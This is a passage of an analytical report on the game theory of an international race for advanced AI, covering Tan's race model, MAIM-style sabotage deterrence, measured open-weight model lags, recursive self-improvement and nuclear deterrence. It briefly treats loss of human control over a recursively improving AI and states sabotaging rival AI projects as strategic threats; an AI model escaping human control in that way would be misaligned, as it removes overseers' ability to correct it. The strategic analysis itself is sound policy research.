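The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. The state prefers to lead whenever (1 − 2*S*)π*V* is greater than *I*, however large the catastrophe would be. The size of the catastrophe does affect whether leading is worthwhile in itself, which requires the leader's total payoff to be above zero. Tan calls the gap between these two conditions the "suicide region", where a state prefers to lead even though it expects a negative payoff from doing so.

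For example, suppose the chance of success is 50 per cent, the benefits are worth 60 to the leader and nothing to the follower, a catastrophe is a loss of 100 for each state, and leading requires an investment of 10. The leader can expect −30 and the follower −50, so each state would rather lead. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the leader would expect −80 and the follower −100, so leading would still be better by 20. In both cases, a state prefers to lead once the benefits exceed 20, but the leader can expect a net gain only if they exceed 120 in the first case and 220 in the second.

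Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits can expect to survive. A more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive in that case, because holding back avoids the war. In Tan's AGI race, holding back does not protect a state from the other's mistake.

The problem gets worse if each government thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a state gives itself a 50 per cent chance of deploying safely but gives its rival only 30 per cent. If a catastrophe does 100 in damage, deploying first reduces the expected damage by 20, which is more than the investment of 10. The state would deploy even if it expected no benefits. Tan calls this advantage the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so a frightening accident could speed up the race if each side blamed the other's carelessness.

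The argument depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If both waited, neither would suffer the catastrophe or pay for deployment, and in the example both would be better off. Tan recognises this in discussing *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. In their model, states choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's states are already racing, so each assumes the other will keep making progress.

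*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gets both results from a series of games between the United States and China. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma. Both states would gain from cooperating, which gives the highest economic growth, but each does better by betraying the other, so they end up sabotaging each other. Adding destabilising new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Surprisingly, so does letting the states play repeatedly, which often helps players cooperate. Cooperation becomes a realistic possibility when Root adds risks that accumulate and threaten both sides, such as misuse and misalignment.

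In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) go further and argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. The disagreement is more about whether either government could trust the other to wait than about the mathematics.

Sabotage could substitute for some of that trust. Tan's states can deploy or wait, but they can't attack each other. Suppose each could stop the other's deployment 80 per cent of the time while losing almost nothing itself. With the original numbers, deploying first would be worth −14, because the state would still lose 10 and have a 20 per cent chance of a gamble worth −20. Waiting would be worth −10, because the rival's deployment would go ahead only 20 per cent of the time. Waiting would then be slightly better, and the benefits would have to exceed 100, instead of 20, before racing became attractive.

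This small extension separates two kinds of stakes that are often combined in the debate. The danger of a shared catastrophe gives the waiting state a strong reason to attack, since sabotage cuts its expected loss from 50 to 10. That danger still cancels out of the racing state's choice, so it makes the threat more believable without making the race more tempting. A larger prize also frightens the rival, but it makes the racing state willing to accept worse odds, and at benefits of 200 it would race despite the sabotage. A threat based on fear of losing control of AI therefore looks more reliable than one based on fear of domination, as long as the racing state doesn't think itself much safer than its rival.

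Tan's discussion of monitoring is also relevant to MAIM, which relies on inspections. He expects reliable information to calm the early part of a race, because a state that knows its rival is years away can spend more time on safety. Near the end, the state that is behind could learn from the same information that it is about to lose, and might then deploy an unsafe system of its own in self-defence. If it had no such system, it would have an obvious reason to attack instead.

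He doubts that voluntary pauses would work, because they leave the payoffs unchanged. He would prefer to make developers post a bond that they forfeit if they deploy an uncertified system, and to guarantee the follower a share of the benefits. In the example, a share of about 45 per cent would keep a state from racing until the benefits justified the risk to both states together.

### When rivals believe in the prize too

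In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, other powers have reason to fight before the United States gets it. Its developer might also fail to control a system powerful enough to overwhelm every rival.

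This is a good answer to anyone who expects both total victory and a passive opponent. An American president can't consistently believe that superintelligence would put China at America's mercy and that a well-informed Chinese government would let it happen. But the argument works only if the Chinese government holds the same belief about the technology. The most dangerous case may be an American government that believes in the prize and thinks China doesn't, because it would expect a large gain and little resistance.

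Delaney puts numbers on these beliefs. He takes the case of an American lead, though he notes that the roles could be reversed, and divides MAIM into three steps:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---:|
| China expects near-total disempowerment if America alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both happen, America backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

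He bases the first estimate on an expectation that China will watch American AI closely and understand more of its implications as the technology improves. He doesn't put it higher partly because many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. On the second step, he thinks China would struggle to trust any American promise to leave it alone, since nothing could enforce the promise after America had won. But Chinese leaders might fear retaliation or expect to catch up without an attack. On the third, he thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. Hawks could still present backing down as weakness, or Washington could mistake a serious warning for a bluff.

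Multiplying the estimates gives his overall figure of about 25 per cent for a slowdown of at least six months. But his second step already includes a delay of that length, so by his estimates the chance of the delay is about 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the delay happens and America then backs down. These are one researcher's judgements, so the exact figures matter less than how they depend on one another.

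A larger prize would probably raise the first two numbers and lower the third. Suppose it raised them to 90 and 80 per cent, and cut the chance of American retreat to 35 per cent. MAIM's overall chance of success would still be about 25 per cent, but the chance of a confrontation, in which China attacks effectively and America refuses to back down, would rise from about 17 per cent to 47 per cent.

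### Making the threat harder to ignore

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an imperfect threat can still slow a racing state and steer it towards safer methods. This also helps to answer the equal-cost objection. If a state can avoid sabotage by keeping people in charge of its AI research, it can still pursue new medicines, better software and many military uses, so it gives up much less by giving in than by losing the project. The offer would appeal less to a government that wanted AI mainly for a strategic monopoly, because it would have to give up the fastest route to one.

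Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in datacentres, mainly because outsiders could monitor these more easily. With an earlier line, a government might also be less tempted to gamble everything on a prize that is still many years away. But the restrictions would also delay ordinary benefits of AI, so a government that gave in would lose more. A government might also find it hard to justify threatening force over a chip factory while the danger was still distant.

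The threatening state could instead increase the penalty for racing by targeting things other than AI, such as trade, military bases or the power grid. This addresses the problem that a failed attempt leaves a state little worse off than if it had never tried. David Manheim, who researches AI risk, proposes making the punishment for defection greater than the gain from it. If the punishment were certain, no rational state would defect, and it wouldn't matter whether sabotage could stop the project.

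A threat of punishment severe enough to outweigh world dominance would be hard to believe. The threatening state could instead threaten to raise the risk of war in stages, which is more credible than threatening to start one. But each stage gives the racing state more time to finish. A punishment planned for after it finishes may come too late, because a state with a strategic monopoly could prevent it.

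Burdette and Demelash recommend nearly the opposite approach. Like Mazarr, they favour resilience, with dispersed and hardened datacentres that would make preventive attacks less attractive. Clark reports that they warn leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they thought force could, without starting a general war, save them from enemies bent on their destruction. Resilient datacentres would make leaders less hopeful that force could work, but would not reduce their fear of being destroyed.

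## The argument that an AI lead would be limited or temporary

Fear of an overwhelming AI prize makes sense only if someone could win one. Critics give four reasons to doubt this, often without distinguishing them: an AI lead might be too small to matter, rivals might close it quickly, turning it into military power might take years, and its benefits might reach even rivals who never catch up.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A country might be far ahead for only a year, too little time to build anything with its advantage, or it might stay slightly ahead for decades while everyone else bought its products. In either case the lead would be contestable, meaning that rivals could close, copy, steal or offset it before it produced lasting power. But evidence that today's gap is small doesn't show that armies adopt new technology slowly, and slow adoption wouldn't stop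 a gap from growing.

### How large a lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether AI would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority to achieve complete world domination. Such an advantage is close to the strategic monopoly that worries Hendrycks and Khoja.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of numbered levels. People who favour racing seem to expect that at some level, the owner of the best AI will dominate everyone who is even one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that a one-level lead is never enough. To dominate its rivals, a state might need to reach level 30 while they were still at level 15. Very advanced AI could overwhelm a country that had only today's systems and still fail to overwhelm one that was slightly behind.

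Wildeford and Delaney think recent history fits this view. Between 2022 and 2025 the United States stayed ahead of China, but AI improved at what they call a "digestible pace", with no sudden jump. The defender of MAIM who commented beneath their article accepts that the gap between states matters more than how advanced either one is, and writes that states would have less reason to sabotage each other if everyone were confident that the gap would stay small. The two sides disagree about whether a small gap could suddenly become a large one.

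### What current measurements show

Most published measurements of AI leads compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The comparison is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because several of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed models are American.

The lag between open and closed models is usually measured as the time since a closed model first matched the open model's current performance. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to an index of general ability. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 51, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. GLM's developer would therefore reach 60 in another 3.4 months only if it improved as fast as the closed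 developers had, and their models would have improved further by that time.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had lagged the leading models by four months on average. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points.

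In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cyber skills and found that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier was narrowing. Epoch AI has since published its own cyber estimate, dated 16 October 2026 and listed on its page *Open-weight models*.

| Measurement | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---:|
| General ability, earlier estimate (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
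| General ability, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cyber, most of 2025 (AISI) | 6–10 months |
| Cyber, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Cyber, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

The two organisations use different tests, so the table doesn't show whether the cyber gap has started to widen again. It does support the claim that the gap is a matter of months.

The true gap may be larger than it appears on public tests, which developers can prepare for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A lag that appears to be four months could therefore be closer to eight. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for these tests may run them badly.

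An average can also hide a weakness in a skill that matters to armed forces. British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's V8 engine. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but came well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These figures cannot rule out a much larger lead later. They cover a period in which people still directed AI research, and they depend on models that testers can use. A company that had automated its research might keep its best model to itself. Frequent changes at the top of the rankings are also weak evidence that one country's lead over another is fragile, because it doesn't help China if one American company overtakes another.

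### Copying, stealing and sharing

A follower has some advantages over a leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Miles Brundage and a co-author that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. The follower can also use distillation, training its own model on the answers of a better one. A well-resourced state could even steal the better model. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

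The best argument that a lead would be short is that a follower could steal the leader's model, even if the follower's own research is poor. But the thief still needs enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it. A stolen model also goes out of date. That hardly matters if the leader improves slowly, but the thief would have to keep stealing if the leader produced a much better model every month.

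Distillation may be a weaker way to catch up. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattacks. If so, a follower that trains on a leading model's answers can gain its general ability more easily than the specialised skills that would matter in a conflict. But one model's results are weak evidence for this.

Rivals could also benefit from a lead they never close. Open-weight models already let governments and companies everywhere use AI that is a few months behind the best, without paying to develop it. A country might remain second for decades and still get better medicines and faster economic growth.

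However, the leader has some choice about what to share. A company has commercial reasons to sell a model that designs drugs, but its government has strong security reasons to withhold one that finds submarines. The benefits that spread most easily will probably be those that frighten rivals least. A Chinese government could therefore gain a lot from American AI and still fear being at America's mercy.

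### From a better model to a stronger army

A government would still have to turn even a large, well-guarded AI lead into something it can use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on a 2023 study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who examined earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Robotics has progressed more slowly than other parts of AI, so reliance on ordinary factories might delay production of even a brilliant weapon design.

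Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader version of this argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products with them and getting organisations to adopt those products. They expect the whole process to take decades, because people and institutions change slowly no matter how good the technology is.

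The political scientist James Fearon describes the military side of the problem in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if AI worked out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well, somebody would still have to build factories and settle thousands of small production questions, and then the armed forces would have to learn to use the swarms. The people involved would want different things and keep information to themselves. Fearon argues that greater intelligence can't simply remove these obstacles.

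Ding has also compared AI competition to a sprint to be first to develop a very advanced AI, followed by a marathon in which states spread it through their economies and collect the benefits over time. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that accidents and misuse will reduce those benefits, so a country that starts later but manages the risks better could overtake the leader.

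For example, suppose AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year. The leader loses 30 a year to accidents, while the follower starts two years later but loses only 10. After nine years both have gained 630, and from then on the follower is ahead. This is a good reason not to treat being first as the whole prize. But the example assumes that the leader spends those nine years running its economy and doesn't use its early advantage to hold the follower back.

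A lead in AI doesn't shrink just because turning AI capabilities into weapons takes a long time. If two countries each need five years to build a new weapon and one starts a year earlier, that country will still have the weapon a year before the other. The delay helps the other country only if it notices what is happening and uses the time to prepare a defence.

The argument is also much weaker for cyberattacks. A government doesn't need a factory to use a new hacking tool, and it could use that tool against a rival's AI project as easily as against the rival's army. Critics who cite the slow spread of electricity or computers therefore have a stronger argument about drones and missiles than about software.

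### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

Rivals with nuclear weapons might not need to match the leader. Fearon points to North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but whose nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. He argues that even huge AI-driven economic growth would not change this. To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, the leader would have to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

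A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons and destroy them all at about the same time. Fearon stresses that many steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse realistically. Suppose a country has 100 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, there would be almost a one-in-ten chance that at least one survived.

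The chances wouldn't be independent. A new way of tracking submarines might expose a whole fleet at once, and one faulty program might spoil the entire attack. But the calculation still shows why impressive targeting isn't enough when a single surviving weapon could destroy a city.

The defender could also adapt. Fearon suggests decoys, unpredictable movements and stricter separation of nuclear command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became very good, a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, as traffickers do with drugs. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop, apparently in part as a response to American missile defence.

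Other specialists are similarly doubtful about a disarming strike. The RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may help states hide their own forces more than it helps them find their enemies'. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his description of AI as a "fog of war machine". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, by contrast, predicts that superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. According to a LawAI commentary, he may be right, but nuclear arsenals could prove quite resistant.

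*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case on the other side. It argues that disarming strikes have always been physically possible but far too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth of today's level. The leader could then afford thousands of radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived. A state without equally good AI would still pay the old prices for its countermeasures.

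Pimpale supports this with the accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and development make up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. He thinks AI could do most of this work. If AI did all of it for free, the companies would still have to build and launch their products, which accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of their spending, so their total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For costs to fall by a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove about 70 to 80 per cent of production costs. Pimpale expects some savings in production, because the price of many components mostly reflects design and testing, but this part of his estimate is less certain.

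His missile defence example requires an even larger change. He imagines the cost of an interceptor falling a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile it targets costs $1 million. A tenfold reduction would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys. Pimpale shows that a very large AI lead might eventually threaten nuclear deterrence, but his figures don't make it likely by the mid-2030s.

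Fearon accepts that better AI could help a country win conventional battles and seize territory that matters less to a nuclear rival. It might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would have much less protection. A country with an AI lead could therefore achieve what Hendrycks and Khoja call subnuclear dominance, even if it could not gain a strategic monopoly.

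Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear deterrence, make the same distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. They think the stakes of AI competition will depend largely on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, even a country with a huge lead will find it hard to impose its wishes on a nuclear-armed rival.

### How a few months could become decisive

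Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Wildeford and Delaney that today's small gap stops being reassuring once one country automates its AI research. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make better AI. They also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on what it would mean to do ten years of research in one year, or even one month.

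Suppose the leader automates its research four months before the follower and then works at a constant higher speed. The follower continues at today's pace until it automates too.

| Speed of automated research | What the leader gains in four months, at today's pace |
|---|---:|
| Twice as fast | 8 months of research |
| Ten years' work in one year | 40 months of research |
| Ten years' work in one month | 40 years of research |

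The follower would still be only four months behind, but it would face AI that had recently seemed far off. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney makes the same point without the figures, arguing that a small gap in time can become a large gap in ability when progress speeds up.

Theft would shrink the gap again. If the follower could steal each new model within a week, a leader working at ten times today's speed would be only about ten weeks of ordinary research ahead. This makes the security of AI companies more important during a recursion than before it. A leader that could keep its models secret for four months would be in a much stronger position.

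The table also assumes that the faster pace continues. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the leader would soon slow down and the follower would have time to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard this as a key uncertainty, and philosophers have argued both sides. The lead would also depend on what the AI improves. Better algorithms could spread through a company's computers almost immediately, but better chips would require new equipment and factories, which take longer to build and are easier for rivals to see.

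Some evidence suggests that the process has begun. Rendall and colleagues write that we are "arguably" seeing its early stages, given how much AI engineering now relies on AI agents that write code. But this is AI-assisted research, which Hendrycks and Khoja themselves distinguish from a recursion. Competitors can often buy or copy the same coding tools, so the tools may speed up everyone's research without widening the gap.

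In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, also think a century's worth of progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps growing without an agreement to slow down. Both forecasts concern a situation nobody has seen, and neither implies that one country would keep the gains.

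A recursion could also leave the leader with no advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a state must control its AI to dominate anyone with it, so the risk of losing control makes a decisive advantage less likely. A recursion is the process most likely to create a decisive lead, but it is also the one most likely to lead to a loss of human control. That should make the prize less attractive to a careful government, though it does not reassure rivals.

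Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can't base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about automated research. This is a good reason for governments to watch for a recursion and prepare for one, but a much weaker reason to attack, because caution also weighs against starting a war with a nuclear power over a lead that might fade within months.

### Recognising a decisive lead

The usual measure of the gap, the follower's lag in months, would not show a sudden speedup by the leader until months later. A lag of four months means the follower has just reached the level the leader passed four months ago. If the leader's research became ten times faster today, the follower would spend the next four months passing through levels the leader had reached at the old pace. The measured lag would stay at four months throughout, while the leader gained 40 months' worth of research.

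A widening gap in scores would be visible sooner, but only if outsiders could test the leader's newest models. A government would learn more from seeing a company hand over its research to AI, or suddenly move most of its computing power from serving customers to internal work. It would probably need spies to detect either change, and the same signs could also appear when recursive self-improvement was about to stall.

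Military preparations would be much easier to see. Pimpale's scenario requires huge numbers of satellites and interceptors, and rivals would notice those well before the leader could rely on them. Rivals might still have time to build more mobile launchers or hide their submarines better. But Pimpale thinks sabotaging the leader's AI would work only at an early stage, since by the time these preparations were visible, the leader would already have trained the systems that designed the weapons.

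A nuclear-armed rival might therefore have time to protect its deterrent after the evidence became clear, but not to stop the AI that threatened it. Even the leader couldn't be sure that its advantage was decisive, because it could fully test a disarming strike only by launching one. Cyberweapons would give even less warning because there would be no launches or construction sites to watch. A rival might not learn how far behind it was until its own systems failed.

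## A simple model of when the threat works

A larger prize can strengthen the threat of sabotage or defeat it, depending on how large the prize is and how reliably sabotage works. The model below is this report's own illustration of that relationship. Its numbers are arbitrary, not estimates of how likely a real attack is.

One state, the racer, chooses whether to bid for AI dominance. If it does, a second state, the rival, notices and chooses whether to sabotage the project. Each state chooses the option with the higher expected value, and both get zero if the racer holds back.

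| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---:|
| *G* | Racer's gain from winning | varies |
| *H* | Harm to the rival if the racer wins | varies |
| *p* | Chance that an undisturbed project wins | 0.5 |
| *s* | Chance that sabotage stops the project | 0.8 at first |
| *k* | Rival's cost of attacking, including any retaliation | 20 |
| *c* | Racer's cost of running the project | 5 |
| *x* | Extra damage to the racer from an attack | 10 |

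### Credibility and potency

The racer has to predict what the rival will do, so it helps to start with the rival. If the rival does nothing, it can expect to lose *pH*. If it attacks, the racer wins only when the sabotage fails and the project then succeeds, so the expected loss falls to (1 − *s*)*pH*. The attack therefore prevents *spH* of harm and costs *k*. The threat is credible if:

*s* · *p* · *H* > *k*

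A racer that expects an attack can expect to gain (1 − *s*)*pG*, and it pays both *c* and *x*. It does better to hold back if:

(1 − *s*) · *p* · *G* < *c* + *x*

This is potency, to use the term from David Abecassis's essay for MIRI. Deterrence requires both conditions.

The harm to the rival appears only in the first condition and the racer's gain only in the second. A threat of sabotage would therefore work best against a project whose success would be terrible for other states and only moderately useful to its owner. Hendrycks and colleagues are mostly concerned with bids for dominance, in which both quantities are very large. To represent that case simply, let *G* and *H* both equal *V*. Deterrence then holds only if:

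*k* / (*s* · *p*) < *V* < (*c* + *x*) / ((1 − *s*) · *p*)

Below the lower limit, or floor, the rival wouldn't bother to attack. Above the upper limit, or ceiling, the racer would go ahead despite an attack. With the numbers in the table, the floor is 50 and the ceiling is 150.

| Prize (*V*) | Harm an attack would prevent, at a cost of 20 | Racer's average result under attack | Outcome |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
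| 30 | 12 | −12 | Racer goes ahead and rival tolerates it |
| 100 | 40 | −5 | Racer holds back |
| 300 | 120 | +15 | Racer goes ahead and rival attacks |

Below a prize of 10, the project wouldn't be worth running even without sabotage. At 30, sabotage would make the project a bad investment, but the racer goes ahead because it knows that the rival has no good reason to attack, and it can expect to gain 10. At 300, the rival intends to attack, but the racer accepts the risk and goes ahead anyway.

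*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* claims that MAIM never reaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. In this model, MAIM reaches one at every prize other than the exact limits, but at a prize of 300 the equilibrium is a race followed by an attack.

The costs *c* and *x* can deter the racer because it avoids them by holding back. In Tan's model, a catastrophe that strikes both states doesn't deter racing, because a state can't protect itself by waiting. He finds that a penalty on the deploying state alone can restore restraint if it is as large as the catastrophe's combined harm to both states. Sabotage is a rough substitute for such a penalty when no court or treaty can impose one.

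### How much vulnerability is enough

If sabotage works only half the time, the floor rises to 80 and the ceiling falls to 60, so the threat can't deter a bid for any prize. If the prize is 80 or less, the rival would let the project continue. If it is more than 80, the rival would attack, but the racer would still consider the bid worth the risk. If sabotage works 95 per cent of the time, the threat can deter bids for prizes between about 42 and 600.

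Better sabotage raises the ceiling much more than it lowers the floor. The floor can't fall below 40, because even a perfect attack costs the rival 20 and the project had only a 50 per cent chance of winning without it. But halving the chance that sabotage fails doubles the ceiling. Raising the success rate of sabotage from 80 to 90 per cent lowers the floor from 50 to about 44 and raises the ceiling from 150 to 300.

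The threat works for a range of prizes only if *s*/(1 − *s*) is greater than *k*/(*c* + *x*). With these costs, sabotage has to succeed more than about 57 per cent of the time. This condition doesn't depend on *p*, the project's own chance of winning, because halving *p* doubles both limits of the range. Doubts about whether superintelligence is achievable therefore change which prizes the threat can work for, but not whether it can work at all.

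This helps settle the dispute over whether stability comes from vulnerability or from stakes. High stakes give the rival a reason to attack, and vulnerability deters the racer from taking the risk, so neither can fully replace the other. If sabotage works less than 57 per cent of the time, raising the stakes only changes the outcome from a race without an attack to a race with one. Even if sabotage always works, a prize of 30 is too small to give the rival a reason to attack.

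In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways of averting attacks on AI projects into protection, retaliation and reassurance. In the model, protection lowers *s*, the threat of retaliation raises *k*, and reassurance lowers *H*. If the prize is 100, the racer could make an attack unprofitable by cutting the chance of successful sabotage below 40 per cent, raising the rival's cost above 40, or persuading the rival that it would lose less than 50. Any of these would avert the attack but also free the racer to go ahead.

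Threatening something harsher doesn't necessarily help the rival. Suppose it can also launch a missile strike that stops the project 95 per cent of the time, at a loss of 60 to itself and an extra loss of 40 to the racer. If the prize is 300, the original attack leaves the rival 100 better off than doing nothing, while the strike leaves it 82.5 better off. The rival would choose the original attack, and a racer that knew this would still go ahead.

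The rival would prefer a missile strike only at prizes above about 533. From there up to a prize of 1,800, the threat of a strike would make the racer hold back again. Between 150 and 533, the threat makes no difference because the rival would prefer a milder option. A government could try to publicly commit to the strike, but it would have an obvious reason to reconsider when the time came to carry it out.

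### Fear that the rival will win in secret

So far, a racer that holds back has lost nothing. But its rival may be running a secret project of its own. Suppose that if the racer holds back, there is a chance *q* that the rival wins in secret and does it harm *V*, and that racing would prevent this. Holding back is then worth −*qV* instead of zero, and the ceiling becomes:

(*c* + *x*) / ((1 − *s*) · *p* + *q*)

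The floor stays where it was, and deterrence is possible only when the ceiling is above it.

| Chance that sabotage works | Floor | Ceiling, *q* = 0 | Ceiling, *q* = 0.05 | Ceiling, *q* = 0.1 | Ceiling, *q* = 0.25 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 42 | 600 | 200 | 120 | 55 |
| 80% | 50 | 150 | 100 | 75 | 43 |
| 50% | 80 | 60 | 50 | 43 | 30 |

When sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, a 5 per cent chance of a secret winner lowers the ceiling from 150 to 100. The range disappears once that chance reaches 20 per cent, and at 25 per cent the ceiling is well below the floor.

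A small amount of distrust lowers the ceiling most when sabotage is most reliable. If sabotage works 95 per cent of the time, the same 5 per cent chance reduces the ceiling by two-thirds. Even if sabotage never failed, the ceiling would be only 300. A government that is already good at sabotage might therefore gain more from letting inspectors into its own laboratories than from improving its attacks, because its rival would have less to fear from holding back.

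If racing would reduce the danger of a secret defeat but not eliminate it, *q* should include only the reduction. A state that is far behind might not be able to prevent its rival's victory by racing, so the fear of a secret defeat gives it less reason to race. This fear is strongest when the states are nearly level.

The threat also has to work in both directions, as Barnett and Scher emphasise. Suppose America could stop a Chinese project 95 per cent of the time, but China could stop an American one only half the time. With the model's costs and a prize of 100, China would hold back and America would race, so deterrence would protect only America.

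### Why the two states don't strike a deal

When the prize is 300, a race is wasteful. The racer can expect to gain 15 and the rival to lose 50, while both would get zero if nobody raced. If the rival paid the racer 30 to stop, both would be better off than if the race and the attack went ahead.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, observes that war is costly, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer. He gives two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to make such a bargain. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement. In the AI case, the racer could take the 30 and continue in secret.

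Preventive war is a commitment problem of this kind. In Fearon's model, one of two states is growing stronger. Each year it demands a share of what they are disputing, and the declining state either accepts or fights a war that settles the dispute permanently.

Suppose the disputed benefits are worth 1 a year and each state values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's, so that the whole future is worth 10. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today but only a 30 per cent chance from next year, and it would lose 2 from fighting whether or not it won. Fighting now is therefore worth 4 to it. If it waits, the stronger state can give it only as much as war would then be worth, which is 1. Even if the declining state receives all of this year's benefits, peace is worth only 1.9 to it, so it fights.

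A permanent even split would be worth 5 to each state, which both would prefer to war. But once the rising state had grown stronger, it would demand more. Fearon's general condition for an attack is:

δ*P*₂ − *P*₁ > *C*(1 − δ)²

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the rising state's chances of victory now and later, *C* is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight both states give to the next period.

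The harm *H* should therefore include the terms a state would have to accept in peacetime. The declining state in Fearon's model fears those terms rather than a future attack. An American government with superintelligence might be able to dictate terms to China on trade or Taiwan without ever attacking it. Good intentions wouldn't remove the problem either, because war still happens in the model even though the states understand each other's motives perfectly.

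Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed it would keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon doesn't think this fear alone caused the war, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war. Similarly, a state with a motive for sabotage won't necessarily carry it out.

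*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a forum post, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops it. His argument fits well if superintelligence would shift power greatly and suddenly, but less well if the shift would be slow, because the rising state could compensate its rival over the intervening years.

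*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains why both size and speed matter. A rising state can avoid war by giving its declining rival most of the benefits today, but there is a limit to what it can give in one year. It can also promise future benefits, but the rival can only count on those the rising state won't be able to seize later. If what the rising state can give now and credibly promise is worth less than what the rival could win by fighting now, there will be a war.

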